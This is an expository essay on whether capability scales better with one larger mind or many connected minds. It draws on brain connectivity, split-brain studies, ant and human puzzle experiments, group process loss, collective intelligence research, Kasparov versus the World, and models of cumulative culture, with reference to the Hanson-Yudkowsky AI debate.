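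It is unclear how to reconcile the constant path length in the first study with the longer paths in the second. The results could depend on which species researchers include, how they divide each brain into regions, and what they count as a connection. But all three studies suggest that larger brains rely more on local organisation.

Human brains also have a few well-placed long-range connections. Ardesch and colleagues compared 57 humans with 20 chimpanzees in 2019. Human connectomes were more modular, yet the connections found only in humans contributed disproportionately to communication across the whole brain. Many of them linked association areas, which combine information from several senses, and some belonged to pathways important for language. Similarly, Changeux and colleagues describe a tightly connected core of frontal, temporal and parietal areas that links more specialised regions.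 They think this core makes information from one part of the brain available to the rest, but they present their wider account of human cognition as a working hypothesis.

Modules can also be useful in themselves. In a simulation that Changeux and colleagues review, fairly modular networks retained more sequences, and for longer, than networks with little modular structure. Modules let activity persist locally without spreading through the whole network. So a brain that connected every neuron to every other might not be better off, even if the wiring took up no space.

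The human arrangement may be slower. *Evolutionary shaping of human brain dynamics* uses human and chimpanzee connectomes in a model that accumulates noisy evidence until it makes a choice. The human version was more accurate than the chimpanzee version when given a long time to decide, but less accurate when given a short time. The paper attributes the chimpanzee version's early advantage to more varied local dynamics and weaker inhibition, so the result isn't a direct measure of wiring delay. In *Cerebral cortical processing time is elongated in human brain evolution*, Itoh, Konoike and colleagues (2022) measured responses to sounds in living humans and other primates, and found that the human cortex responds later. They expected this because signals pass through more neurons in a larger brain.

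Electron microscopes show individual synapses, but only in tiny samples. Wildenberg and colleagues reported in 2021 that neurons in part of the macaque visual cortex receive two to five times fewer synapses than similar neurons in mice. If that holds elsewhere, assuming a fixed 10,000 synapses per neuron overestimates how connected large brains are, and direct links become rarer even faster than the opening arithmetic implies. Loomba and colleagues compared mouse, macaque and human cortex in 2022. The share of inhibitory neurons, whose signals quiet other neurons, was about 2.5 times as large in humans as in mice, but the main difference was a larger network of connections among the inhibitory neurons themselves. Counting neurons or synapses would not reveal such a change in which neurons connect to each other.

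### Cutting the main channel

Brain size and connectivity vary together across species. Surgery that cuts the corpus callosum comes closer to changing connectivity alone, because the patient keeps essentially the same neurons. By common estimates, the callosum has about 200 million fibres and the cortex has 16 billion neurons, so at most about one cortical neuron in 80 sends a fibre through the callosum.

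Besides failing to combine "hot" and "dog", many patients cannot name an unseen object in their left hand, although the same hand can pick it out again by touch. They also find it hard to learn new movements that require both hands to work together.

Patients whose callosum has been cut keep most of their abilities. They usually have the same personality, hold ordinary conversations, score about as well on intelligence tests, and can still tie their shoes. Some tasks become easier. Most people struggle to draw a different shape with each hand at the same time, but these patients can do it with little interference. Luck and colleagues found in 1989 that patients also searched a display about twice as fast when its items were spread across both sides of their visual field, as if each hemisphere were searching its own half. People with an intact callosum showed no such gain.

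The stable test scores are weak evidence that the channel contributes little to intelligence. The left hemisphere may handle most of the processing for verbal tests with or without it, and by the time of surgery each hemisphere has had years to learn with the other's help. Having fewer seizures after surgery could also improve scores. Studying people born without a corpus callosum avoids some of these problems, although their brains develop differently from the start. Many have intelligence in the normal range but more trouble with complex or unfamiliar problems, where a lack of communication between the hemispheres would be expected to matter.

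Healthy brains seem to adjust how much their hemispheres cooperate. In experiments where people can process a display in one hemisphere or both, they appear to use one for simple tasks and both for harder ones. Sending information between hemispheres takes time, so dividing a task is probably worthwhile only when there is enough work to share.

### How far a large brain is one system

If parts count as one system to the extent that each can use the others' internal states before its next step, a large brain is one system only locally. Neighbouring neurons can respond to each other almost at once, but two regions in opposite hemispheres often take several steps before either receives the other's signals, and those signals carry only part of what each region has computed.

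The parts of a brain are still far more closely connected than the members of a group. If each fibre in the corpus callosum carried only one bit per second, together they would carry about five million times as much information as speech, which carries 39 bits per second. The parts of a brain also develop together in one body, so they can exchange signals without a shared language.

The argument that dividing a system can only make it less capable assumes that the undivided system has all the connections it could use, but no large brain does. When Yudkowsky imagines researchers with brains four times as large, the fair comparison is between two ways of organising partly separate modules, with much better channels between the modules in the larger brain. The extra wiring reduces the larger brain's advantage, but the returns on size measured in animals already include this reduction, so it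 should not be subtracted again.

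## Groups working on one problem: ants and people

Groups can solve problems together even when their members can communicate only a little. It is hard to test whether a group does better than one of its members, because individuals and groups rarely face the same problem. *The 2024 Motile Active Matter Roadmap* (2024) proposes puzzles that work at any scale, so that researchers can look for the hardest one that each size of group can solve.

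In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) used a puzzle in which the solver has to move a large T-shaped load through three chambers connected by two narrow slits. The load fits through only with an indirect sequence of moves, and most of the obvious moves are wrong.

The researchers built the maze in different sizes with the same proportions. Longhorn crazy ants, which are about 3 millimetres long, tried it alone, in groups of about seven and in groups of about 80. People tried it alone, in groups of six to nine and in groups of 26, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024). The people were volunteers. The ants pulled their load because it had been stored overnight in a bag of cat food.

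Some human groups could talk freely. Others could not speak or gesture, wore surgical masks and sunglasses, and could influence each other only by pulling on handles that measured force. Ants in this task also communicate mainly through the load. They can leave scent trails, but Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, points out in Nautilus' *The Collective Power of Ants* (2025) that a trail would only show the direction of the nest, which each ant already knows.

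Giancotti, in *My Notes on*, a commentary that quotes the paper at length, gives these approximate results:

| Solver | Measure | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One ant | Solved it at all | Very few |
| About 7 ants | Solved it at all | About half |
| About 80 ants | Solved it at all | All |
| One person | Solved it in under 13 attempts | 60% |
| Human groups that could not talk | Solved it in under 13 attempts | 17% |
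| Human groups that could talk | Solved it in under 13 attempts | 75% |

The ant and human percentages measure different things, so they can be compared within each species but do not show that 80 ants did better than one person. Ants clearly did much better in larger groups, while people did much worse in silent groups and only slightly better in groups that talked.

### How the ants improved

No ant needs to understand the maze. An ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, whichever way the load is moving. After that she pulls in the direction it is already moving, as *Connecting cooperative transport by ants with the physics of self-propelled particles* (2023) describes. Ants keep letting go and being replaced, so a moving load usually has both newcomers pulling towards the nest and other ants following its motion.

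Group size determines how well the ants' pulls combine. In *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size* (2025), loads moved erratically when carried by two to four ants and in an orderly way when carried by larger groups. Because every ant holds the same object, each feels the combined pull of the others, and this influence grows in proportion to group size.

The researchers describe this with a model from the physics of magnets. In a simplified textbook version, *m* is the average alignment of the ants, from 0 if their pulls cancel out to 1 if they all pull the same way, and

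*m* = tanh(*kNm*),

where *N* is the number of ants and *k* is the influence of each. The function tanh rises steeply at first and then levels off at 1. If *kN* is below 1, the only solution is *m* = 0, so any shared direction soon dies out. Above 1, a shared direction can sustain itself. If *k* were 0.1, seven ants would have no lasting direction, 15 would have an alignment of about 0.86, and 80 would pull almost perfectly together.

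A large group that hits a wall therefore keeps pulling and slides along it until the load reaches an opening, much as a person can get through many mazes by keeping one hand on the wall. The load occasionally drifts away and hits the wall somewhere else, which keeps the group from circling endlessly. Small groups move more randomly and get stuck in dead ends. Dreyer and colleagues call large groups' persistence a short-term memory. It exists only in the group's shared motion, since no single ant has to remember where the load was going.

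But a group that only followed its own motion could not find the nest, so it needs the newcomers' sense of direction. Simulations suggest that groups near the transition between disorder and order respond most strongly to an informed ant. *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size* tested this with a robot that tugged on a hinged load. Reversing the load's direction took about the force of two or three ants.

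Ants combine individual and collective behaviour differently at other obstacles. When something blocks the way to the nest, the group swings from side to side, which can carry the load around the obstacle. *Emergent oscillations assist obstacle negotiation during ant cooperative transport* found that this motion arises from the same two kinds of pull, without any ant needing to sense the obstacle. Collective motion also helps ants roll a load over rocks, but it can trap them in dead ends. Individual ants then use their knowledge of the route to lead the group out (CORDIS's *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness*).

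### Why the people did not

A person can understand the puzzle and plan a route through it, and Feinerman told Nautilus that one person solves it more easily than a large group of ants. But in a silent group, people have different plans and no way to explain them. The force meters showed that when a few people started to pull, the load moved in the direction of their combined force and the others quickly joined in. Dreyer and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among the first to pull.

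A majority vote does badly when the right move is not the obvious one. If 40 percent of people would choose the right move on their own, then by the jury theorem a majority of nine independent voters chooses it only 27 percent of the time, and a majority of 25 only 15 percent.

People in the silent groups may also have pulled in the direction they expected others to choose, even when they preferred another, because this was the easiest way to reach agreement. A group can then settle on a move that most of its members think is wrong. Some of the difficulty may have been physical, though, since people standing around a large load could not all see the whole maze.

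Groups that could talk spent tens of seconds discussing before they moved, and were more willing to try less obvious moves. This made them slower overall, with little benefit. The Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* puts their performance at about the level of the average member, below that of the best. Dreyer and colleagues conclude that talking did little to help a group recognise a competent member and follow her lead.

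### How far the result reaches

On average, people did better than ants. The overlap was small, with only the best ant groups outperforming the worst human ones. The Times of Israel's *Ants have more ‘group smarts’ than humans, Israeli study finds* nevertheless reported that the ants "won", and PBS's *The Intelligence Test Where Ants Beat Humans* made a similar claim. The finding that people did worse in groups depends on the ban on talking, and Feinerman acknowledges that it holds "when the communication scheme was equated".

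The experiment did not compare one large brain with several small ones that had the same total number of neurons either. Eighty ants have 20 million neurons in total if each has 250,000, which is probably an overestimate, and a human brain has about 4,300 times as many. The larger ant groups also had more neurons in total than the smaller ones. The results suggest that extra ants help, but not that 80 ant brains do more than one insect brain with 20 million neurons would.

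The choice of species and task also favoured the ants. Only about 1 percent of ant species carry heavy loads together, and longhorn crazy ants do it routinely. Most of the people were presumably less practised at moving large objects in silence with 25 others. Giancotti points out that they also had no training, no pen and paper, and no long period to reflect. The load could only move in one direction at a time, so a group could not divide up the maze or test several routes at once.

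Dreyer and colleagues conclude that simple minds can easily scale up in number, while complex ones need extensive communication to cooperate well. This plausibly explains their results, but one puzzle and two species are a narrow basis for a general rule.

### Process loss

In 1972, the psychologist Ivan Steiner proposed a way to describe how groups fall short:

actual output = potential output − process losses.

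A group's potential output is what it could achieve if it used its members' abilities as well as the task allows. Process losses are the part of that output it fails to achieve because members coordinate badly, make less effort or choose the wrong person's idea.

The talking groups' 75 percent success rate in the maze looks worse under Steiner's equation. Suppose people differ in ability, and the 60 percent who succeeded alone would always succeed. A random group of seven would then include at least one such person 99.8 percent of the time, so a group that reliably followed its best member would almost never fail. This probably overstates the groups' potential, because some of the individual successes must have been luck.

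Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, published the classic measurements in 1913. Men pulling a rope alone exerted an average force of 85.3 kilograms. In groups of seven the average was 65.0 kilograms per man, and in groups of 14 it was 61.4. Fourteen men therefore pulled about ten times as hard as one. Another set of figures in the same work shows a steeper decline, to 93 percent of individual output in pairs and 49 percent in groups of eight.

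Ringelmann mainly blamed poor coordination, since people rarely pull at exactly the same moment. In 1974, Ingham and colleagues separated this from lower effort by blindfolding volunteers and telling them others were pulling behind them, when they were actually pulling alone. Volunteers who believed they had one partner pulled at about 90 percent of their solo strength, and those who believed they had two or more pulled at about 85 percent. Real groups of six had managed about 78 percent, so lower effort seems to explain most of the loss in that experiment.

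Latané, Williams and Harkins ran a similar experiment with shouting in 1979. People in real groups of six each produced 36 percent of the sound they could produce alone. Those who wrongly believed that five others were shouting with them produced 74 percent. Reduced effort therefore cut output by about a quarter, and poor coordination roughly halved what was left (0.74 × 0.49 ≈ 0.36). The coordination loss includes sound waves from different people partly cancelling out, so this split is specific to shouting.

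### What the task does with members' abilities

A group's potential output depends on how the task combines what its members can do. Suppose five people working alone would score 2, 4, 4, 5 and 10 on a task.

| Type of task | Example | What sets the result | Potential output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjunctive | Solving a riddle | The best member | 10 |
| Additive | Pulling a rope | The sum of all contributions | 25 |
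| Compensatory | Estimating a quantity | The average of all contributions | 5 |
| Conjunctive | Climbing while roped together | The weakest member | 2 |

On compensatory tasks, independent errors partly cancel out. For example, when people guess the number of marbles in a jar, the average is often closer to the truth than most of the guesses, as *An associative account of collective learning* notes.

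On additive tasks, potential output grows in proportion to the number of members, but on disjunctive tasks, which depend on the best member, it grows much more slowly. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of three people is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten 1.54, and the best of a hundred 2.51. Going from ten people to a hundred raises the best member's expected ability by about one standard deviation. On conjunctive tasks, which depend on the weakest member, adding people lowers the group's potential, because the weakest member is on average below the mean by the same amounts.

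A hard research problem may be close to disjunctive if it needs one key idea and others can recognise that idea once someone has it. Adding people then helps mainly by raising the chance that the group includes an exceptional member. But if each member must contribute a different part of the solution, the group may be able to solve a problem that none of them could solve alone.

### When groups beat their best member

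Some puzzles let group members build on each other's reasoning, and on these, groups have beaten the best of an equal number of people working alone. In 2006, Laughlin and colleagues reported an experiment in which 760 students solved letters-to-numbers problems, either alone or in groups of two to five. The letters A to J stand for the digits 0 to 9 in an unknown order, so there are about 3.6 million possible codes. On each turn, the solver proposes a sum in letters, receives the answer in letters, and guesses what one letter stands for.

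A well-chosen sum can reveal much more than one such as A + B. The ten digits add up to 45, so adding all ten letters gives a two-letter answer that identifies the codes for 4 and 5.

Groups of three, four and five needed fewer turns than the best of an equal number of people working alone, and proposed more complex sums. Pairs only matched the better of two people working alone. Groups of five did no better than groups of three. These problems suit groups because a member with a good idea can prove that it works, and others can catch mistakes in the arithmetic. The people in the maze, by contrast, had to judge whether a move would work before they tried it, and the silent ones could not point out mistakes.

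Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) studied how the benefit of working in a group changes with the complexity of a task. They asked 1,200 people to assign imaginary students to rooms in a way that maximized the students' total satisfaction and followed rules about who could live together or nearby. Adding students, rooms and rules makes the problem more complex without changing its type. Before any rules apply, six students and four rooms allow 4,096 possible assignments, while 18 students and eight rooms allow about 18 quadrillion.

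All participants first worked alone, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to work in groups of three or independently. They compared the groups with sets of three independent workers, measuring efficiency as score relative to time. On complex versions of the task, groups were about as fast as the fastest of the three independent workers and more efficient than the most efficient one. On simple versions, groups were less efficient than the most efficient independent worker, presumably because discussion took time and could improve little.

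The groups explored more solutions, but the highest-scoring individuals found better ones. Even on complex versions of the problem, the groups' advantage was getting good results quickly, not finding the best solution. Someone who had plenty of time and already knew which of the three people was the best solver might have preferred that person to the group. Teams of language models can also do worse than their best member.

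### Is there a general group intelligence?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a general intelligence factor. In 2010, Woolley and colleagues claimed to have found a similar factor for groups. They had 699 people work in groups of two to five on puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiations. A single factor accounted for about 43 percent of the variation in scores between groups. It also predicted how well groups did on a later task, such as playing draughts against a computer.

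The factor correlated only weakly with members' average intelligence (0.15) and with the intelligence of the best member (0.19). It correlated more strongly with members' ability to read emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26) and with how evenly they took turns to speak. This suggested that how people worked together mattered more than how able they were.

The link with individual intelligence could be weak partly because random groups differ less in average ability than individuals do. Suppose ability has a standard deviation of 15, and performance equals average ability plus random variation that also has a standard deviation of 15. Among individuals, ability and performance would correlate at 0.71. Among groups of three, average ability would have a standard deviation of only 8.7, and the correlation would fall to 0.5, even though ability mattered just as much. That is still far above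 0.15, so the smaller differences in ability can't be the whole explanation.

Bates and Gupta came to nearly the opposite conclusion in 2017. In three studies with 312 people, members' own intelligence accounted for about 80 percent of the differences in group intelligence, while turn-taking and the number of women had no reliable effect. Their studies were smaller than Woolley and colleagues', so the 80 percent figure is imprecise. In the same year, Credé and Howardson reanalysed earlier data and questioned whether a general factor existed. They argued that the correlations between tasks were often weak, and that groups that made little effort on any task could have produced some of them.

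Riedl and colleagues, who included Woolley, replied in 2021 with a combined analysis of 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor that predicted performance on other tasks. How groups collaborated was the best predictor of this factor, followed by members' skill and then group composition. The analysis provides much stronger evidence for the factor than the original study did. It is less convincing about the cause, because skilled people may also be better at dividing work and choosing a strategy. If so, individual skill explains part of the effect credited to collaboration.

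The dispute also matters less to the choice between one mind and many than the term "group intelligence" suggests. The factor measures how groups differ from each other, and some groups could consistently do better than others even if every group did worse than its best member.

### Kasparov against the World

Yudkowsky uses Kasparov's 1999 win over the World Team as an example of one stronger mind beating many weaker ones. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part in the four-month game, and each side had about a day per move. Microsoft, which hosted the game, appointed four young players to recommend moves before each vote: Étienne Bacrot, Florin Felecan, Irina Krush and Elisabeth Pähtz.

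Most of the useful work was also done before the votes. Participants analysed positions on a public forum, some with the help of chess programs, and a grandmaster school in St Petersburg contributed its own analysis. Krush, who was 15, and a few helpers collected the best of this into a large tree of possible continuations. On the tenth move she recommended an idea that was new in that position. The World adopted it and followed her recommendations on every move from then until the fiftieth.

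The World therefore worked more like a research team with an editor than like thousands of independent voters. Most participants only needed to recognise whose analysis to trust, not find a good move themselves. The talking groups in the maze found this difficult, but the chess players had weeks to see whose recommendations held up.

The arrangement began to fail near the end. On move 51 the World rejected Krush's recommendation, amid claims that someone had voted many times, and on move 58 her analysis appeared too late to guide most voters. Many commentators blamed the World's 58th move for the defeat, although the position may already have been lost.

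Kasparov's rating was about 2,850. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 2,400 would have an expected score against him of

1 / (1 + 10^(450/400)) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 percent, counting a draw as half a win. Staying close to level for some fifty moves suggests that the World played well above that standard, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game. But he also had the white pieces and could read his opponents' plans on the forum, and one game can't show how much stronger he was than the team.

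The World's strength in 1999 does not seem to have come from voting alone. In 1996, Anatoly Karpov beat a similar online World team in 32 moves, when voters had only minutes for each move and no organised analysis to follow. The extra time in 1999 may have helped as much as the organisation, since people who have to vote within minutes can make little use of a forum.

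## Populations that accumulate knowledge

The World Team that played Kasparov also drew on chess theory that other players had developed over centuries. People depend on such inherited knowledge for nearly everything they do, and some writers conclude that human capability isn't mainly a property of individual brains. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. What a person can do depends mostly on knowledge and tools that many other minds have built up.
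2. How much knowledge a population builds up depends on how many people it has and how they learn from one another.
3. So capability belongs largely to the population.
4. So more minds, with better connections between them, should add more capability than a better single mind would.

The last step doesn't follow from the others, because knowledge could depend heavily on the number of learners and even more on each learner's ability.

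### Versions of the argument

Hanson used the argument against Yudkowsky's expectation that a single AI might improve itself fast enough to overtake everyone else. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which collects their blog posts from 2008, his test case is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who saw by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and videoconferencing. If a small group could pull far ahead by improving its own tools, this one should have, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argues that a few key insights are rarely enough, and that useful tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

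Yudkowsky replied that the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement matters most. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. But Engelbart's team is only one case, and it could improve its software but not its programmers' brains, so its failure is weak evidence about a system that could improve both.

Magnus Vinding argues in *Reflections on Intelligence* that a tribe of thirty humans and a tribe of thirty chimpanzees "rule the Earth about equally little" (quoted and assessed in Sotala, 2017, *Disjunctive AI scenarios*). In his view, humans differ mainly in their capacity to accumulate information, especially through language, and this capacity becomes powerful only when millions of people cooperate. He concludes that an AI would have to match human society, rather than one human, before it could do without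 us.

Sotala found this the most compelling version of the argument so far but doubted Vinding's claim that much of the know-how that runs an economy exists only in people's habits and can't easily be copied. Sotala answered that such knowledge is essentially pattern recognition, which machines were getting better at, and that businesses would reorganise to give machines the data. The population also doesn't have to be human. Sotala describes a scenario from J. Storrs Hall in which AIs trade with people at first but increasingly with each other. To a digital mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, an hour's wait for a human colleague would feel like six weeks.

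Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich call a society and its networks of learners a "collective brain". They attribute most inventions to luck, small improvements and new combinations of existing ideas. They expect innovation to depend on how many people share ideas, how accurately they learn, and how much they differ.

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) extends the argument to AI. It describes primate social groups, language and written institutions as earlier leaps in intelligence, each produced by a new way for minds to work together. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy. Evans and colleagues expect more powerful AI to come from "richer social systems" of people and AI agents, not "a single colossal oracle".

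Evans and colleagues draw part of their evidence from language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning often takes the form of a debate between different perspectives, and encouraging such debate made the models more accurate. But the whole debate takes place in one model, with one set of parameters and one context window, so the finding fits at least as well with the view that a single system can imitate a team. Evans and colleagues also say that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, but group size was a poor predictor of success in MacLean and colleagues' self-control tests.

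### How a larger population can keep more skill

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, proposed a mechanism for the effect of numbers. Suppose a skill such as basket-making has a score, and each generation learns it as follows:

1. Each of *N* learners tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation.
2. Most of them do worse. The most common result is α points below the person they copied.
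3. Results vary, with a spread that depends on β, so a few learners get lucky or notice an improvement and do better than that person.
4. The best of the new generation becomes the person whom the next generation copies.

The results follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve with a long tail of unusually good outcomes. The best of *N* draws from it is on average β(0.577 + ln *N*) above the most common result, so average skill changes in each generation by

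−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

Skill grows if *N* is above e^(α/β − 0.577) and declines if it is below. With α = 5 and β = 1, the critical size is about 83 learners.

| Learners | Chance that at least one beats the person they copy | Average change in skill per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13% | −1.4 |
| 83 | 43% | 0 |
| 100 | 49% | +0.2 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | +2.5 |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | +4.8 |

Every learner in the table has the same ability, and the average learner in each generation scores 4.4 points lower than the person they copied. Larger populations progress only because they have more chances of an exceptional result and everyone in the next generation can find and copy whoever achieved it.

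Gains grow with the logarithm of population size, so each tenfold increase in population adds the same 2.3 points per generation. Reducing the typical loss from 5 points to 4 has the same effect as multiplying the population by 2.7, and it lowers the critical size from 83 to 31. The formula therefore gives no general reason to prefer more learners to better ones.

### Tasmania and the tool kits of Oceania

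Henrich developed the model to explain the history of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia 12,000 to 10,000 years ago. According to Henrich, over roughly the next 8,000 years Tasmanians probably lost technologies including bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets, fishing spears and boomerangs. He argues that isolation left too few people learning from each other to maintain the more difficult skills.

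In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reply that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, probably about 4,000 years ago. Bone points are easy to make, requiring little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making seaworthy bark canoes, woven baskets and waterproof shelters, which were all harder to make. If the population was too small to sustain difficult skills, it is odd that people lost an easy one and kept these.

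Henrich, Boyd and colleagues respond in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that little depends on one example, and they leave Tasmania for a separate paper. That is a reasonable defence of the general theory, but it leaves Tasmania as weak evidence.

In 2010, Kline and Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten societies in Oceania. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 types of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaii had 250 times as many people but only 5.5 times as many types. These two cases alone would imply about 24 percent more types for each doubling of the population. But the relationship between population and number of types was far from exact. The Trobriand Islands had 8,000 people and 19 types, while Yap had fewer than 5,000 people and 43 types.

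Other comparisons give conflicting results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger populations had richer and more complex tool kits across 40 groups of farmers and herders. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that in hunter-gatherers, the risk that food will run out predicts the complexity of tool kits better than population density does. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause. Only two supported an effect of population, and neither accounted for specialisation. Larger societies have more full-time smiths and carpenters, who could make better tools because they practise more, whether or not more people are learning the craft.

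Henrich and colleagues object that many of the negative studies used census figures, whereas the theory concerns the number of people who share information. A group of 500 that often trades with its neighbours may belong to a much larger pool of learners. The objection is fair, but it also makes the theory hard to refute with field data, because almost every known society had such contacts and researchers can rarely measure them. Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, add that population size limits what people can maintain but does not determine what they need. A large population with easily caught food might have simple tools because it has no use for complicated ones.

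### Does everyone have to copy the best?

Vaesen and colleagues also criticise the assumption that learners copy the most skilled person. In many small societies, children learn mainly from their parents. Simulations show no link between population size and skill when everyone copies only a parent or only the most common behaviour.

The original model already allows for copying from parents. If a fraction *p* of learning comes from the best performer and the rest from parents, the change in skill per generation becomes

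*p*[−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)].

With *p* = 0.1, a thousand learners gain 0.25 points per generation instead of 2.5, but the critical size is still 83. The link disappears only when *p* is zero. Henrich and colleagues cite evidence that people usually learn from their parents first and later switch to someone more successful, as when Aka foragers learn from great hunters. Their reply seems convincing on this point because the mechanism works with only some selective copying.

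It is less clear what happens after skill declines. Vaesen and colleagues give the example of a population that once caught 100 fish a day with nets and now catches 90. It could switch to simpler fishing lines, as Henrich's explanation requires, but it could also practise more, trade for food, or accept the smaller catch because it has fewer people to feed.

Laboratory experiments avoid some of the problems of field data. In 2013, Derex and colleagues showed groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people how to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets. Derex and Mesoudi report that larger groups' tools were less likely to deteriorate and more likely to improve, and that larger groups more often kept both kinds of tool in use. They count five experiments from four research teams that support an effect of group size.

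There are also negative results. In an experiment with paper planes, people learned from one, two or four predecessors, and flight distance improved only for those with one predecessor. Derex and Mesoudi point out that participants had to watch every predecessor for 90 seconds and could not concentrate on the best. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Reply to Martens*, accept that cues such as prestige might have helped the larger groups but say this needs more evidence.

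None of this compares the effect of adding a person with the effect of making each person more able. A group of 16 has eight times as many brains as a group of two, so it would be surprising if the extra people never helped.

### When more connection makes a group worse

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) kept the number of people fixed and changed who could learn from whom. They divided 144 students into 24 groups of six. Each student had 72 trials to develop a remedy for a virtual virus by combining three ingredients at a time. The six starting ingredients allow 56 combinations, each with a score. Two of them also unlock a new ingredient, A1 or B1.

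A1 leads to A2 and then A3, and B1 leads to B2 and then B3. Each new ingredient allows higher scores than the one before. The next discovery after A3 and B3 requires a combination that includes both.

In 12 groups, every student saw all the others' results after each trial. The other 12 groups each worked as three pairs, and for the first 36 trials students saw only their partner's results. After that, each student made one three-trial visit to another pair, with only one student away at a time.

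| Discovery | Fully connected groups (of 12) | Partly connected groups (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 6 | 11 |
| B3 | 4 | 8 |
| Both | 0 | 7 |

If the arrangement made no difference, a gap as large as seven groups to none would occur in only about one in 200 experiments. All seven groups that found both ingredients then combined them.

Fully connected groups scored higher at first because good discoveries spread quickly. In almost 70 percent of cases, participants adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials. But this also put everyone on the same path, and once a group had A2, going back to try B1 meant accepting lower scores for a while. On average, fully connected groups found their best solution after 35 trials, halfway through the experiment.

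The numbers in the table fit this explanation. If finding A3 did not affect the chance of finding B3, about two fully connected groups and about seven partly connected groups should have found both. Seven partly connected groups did, but no fully connected groups did, as if finding one had kept them from finding the other.

Separation did not guarantee diversity. In each of three partly connected groups, all the pairs happened to take the same path, so visitors brought nothing new. This is about what one would expect if each pair chose at random, since three pairs would then agree a quarter of the time. In two other groups the pairs started on different paths, but after a visit everyone switched to whichever path was further along.

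These groups did worse with more information, which is consistent with the proof that dividing a system can't improve its best possible performance. A fully connected group could have ignored most of what it saw and worked in pairs. Its members had little reason to do so, because the researchers paid them for their own total scores. They also weren't allowed to talk, so they couldn't agree to divide up the search. A single planner in charge of all six could have sent three people down each path and told everyone about every result. The experiment is therefore evidence about how people tend to use information, not about the best use they could make of it.

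The design also favoured partial separation, because progress beyond the third level required both paths and visitors could learn a recipe at a glance. In an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts, participants searched a map for its most valuable point, and better-connected groups did better. Participants could move to any point at any time, so a group that had settled on a poor solution could still find a better one with a single lucky guess.

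Outside the laboratory, small isolated groups also lose skills, so Derex and Boyd expect an intermediate amount of contact to work best. Derex, Perreault and Boyd found this in a model in *Divide and conquer* (2018). The best amount probably depends on what people are learning. Derex and Mesoudi suggest that skills that take many demonstrations to learn may need dense networks, while ideas that are easy to copy and check may develop faster in sparse ones.

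Real societies often have something like this structure. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes a study of the BaYaka, hunter-gatherers who live in separate camps. The BaYaka use 32 medicinal plants, but the study found nobody who knew all of them. The group knows more than any of its members, and visits between camps let people combine what they know.

### How much do extra researchers add?

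Economists face a similar question when they estimate how research output grows with the number of researchers. In a widely used model that Charles Jones published in 1995, the number of new ideas per year is proportional to

*R*^λ × *A*^φ,

where *R* is the number of researchers and *A* is the stock of existing knowledge. The exponent λ measures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If λ is 0.5, they produce 2^0.5, or 1.41, times as many, because some of them pursue the same discoveries. Ten times as many researchers would then produce 3.2 times as many ideas. The exponent φ measures whether earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder.

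Estimates of λ are very uncertain, partly because growth data alone can't separate it from φ. In steady growth, knowledge grows λ/(1 − φ) times as fast as the number of researchers. If the number of researchers grows by 3 percent a year and knowledge by 1 percent, λ could be 1 and φ could be −2, which would mean no duplication but problems that quickly get harder. Values of λ = 0.5 and φ = −0.5 fit equally well. Economists often assume a value of λ between 0.5 and 1.

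The same ambiguity affects Yudkowsky's remark that science scales poorly with the number of scientists. Slow progress despite many more scientists could mean a low λ, a low φ or both. Patents and papers are poor counts of ideas, which makes the cause harder to identify. If a growing field has to recruit less able people, λ will look lower than it is.

Doubling the number of learners may not always speed up progress by the same amount. In Henrich's formula with the earlier numbers, going from 100 to 200 learners makes progress nearly five times as fast, because 100 is only just above the critical size. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 makes it only 28 percent faster. How the learners are organised probably matters too. Researchers who don't know about each other's work may repeat it, but in the fully connected groups in Derex and Boyd's experiment, everyone knew what the others were doing and worked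 on variations of the same remedy.

### What culture requires of individual brains

Culture can accumulate only if individuals can learn it. Yudkowsky makes a version of this argument when he doubts that any number of chimpanzees could learn linear algebra, and Henrich's formula provides another. If the typical loss in copying a skill were 13 points instead of 5, the critical population size would rise from 83 to about 250,000, roughly the number of wild chimpanzees by common estimates. Every member of that population would also have to be able to watch the best performer. A moderate difference in how well individuals learn can therefore matter more than an enormous difference in population size.

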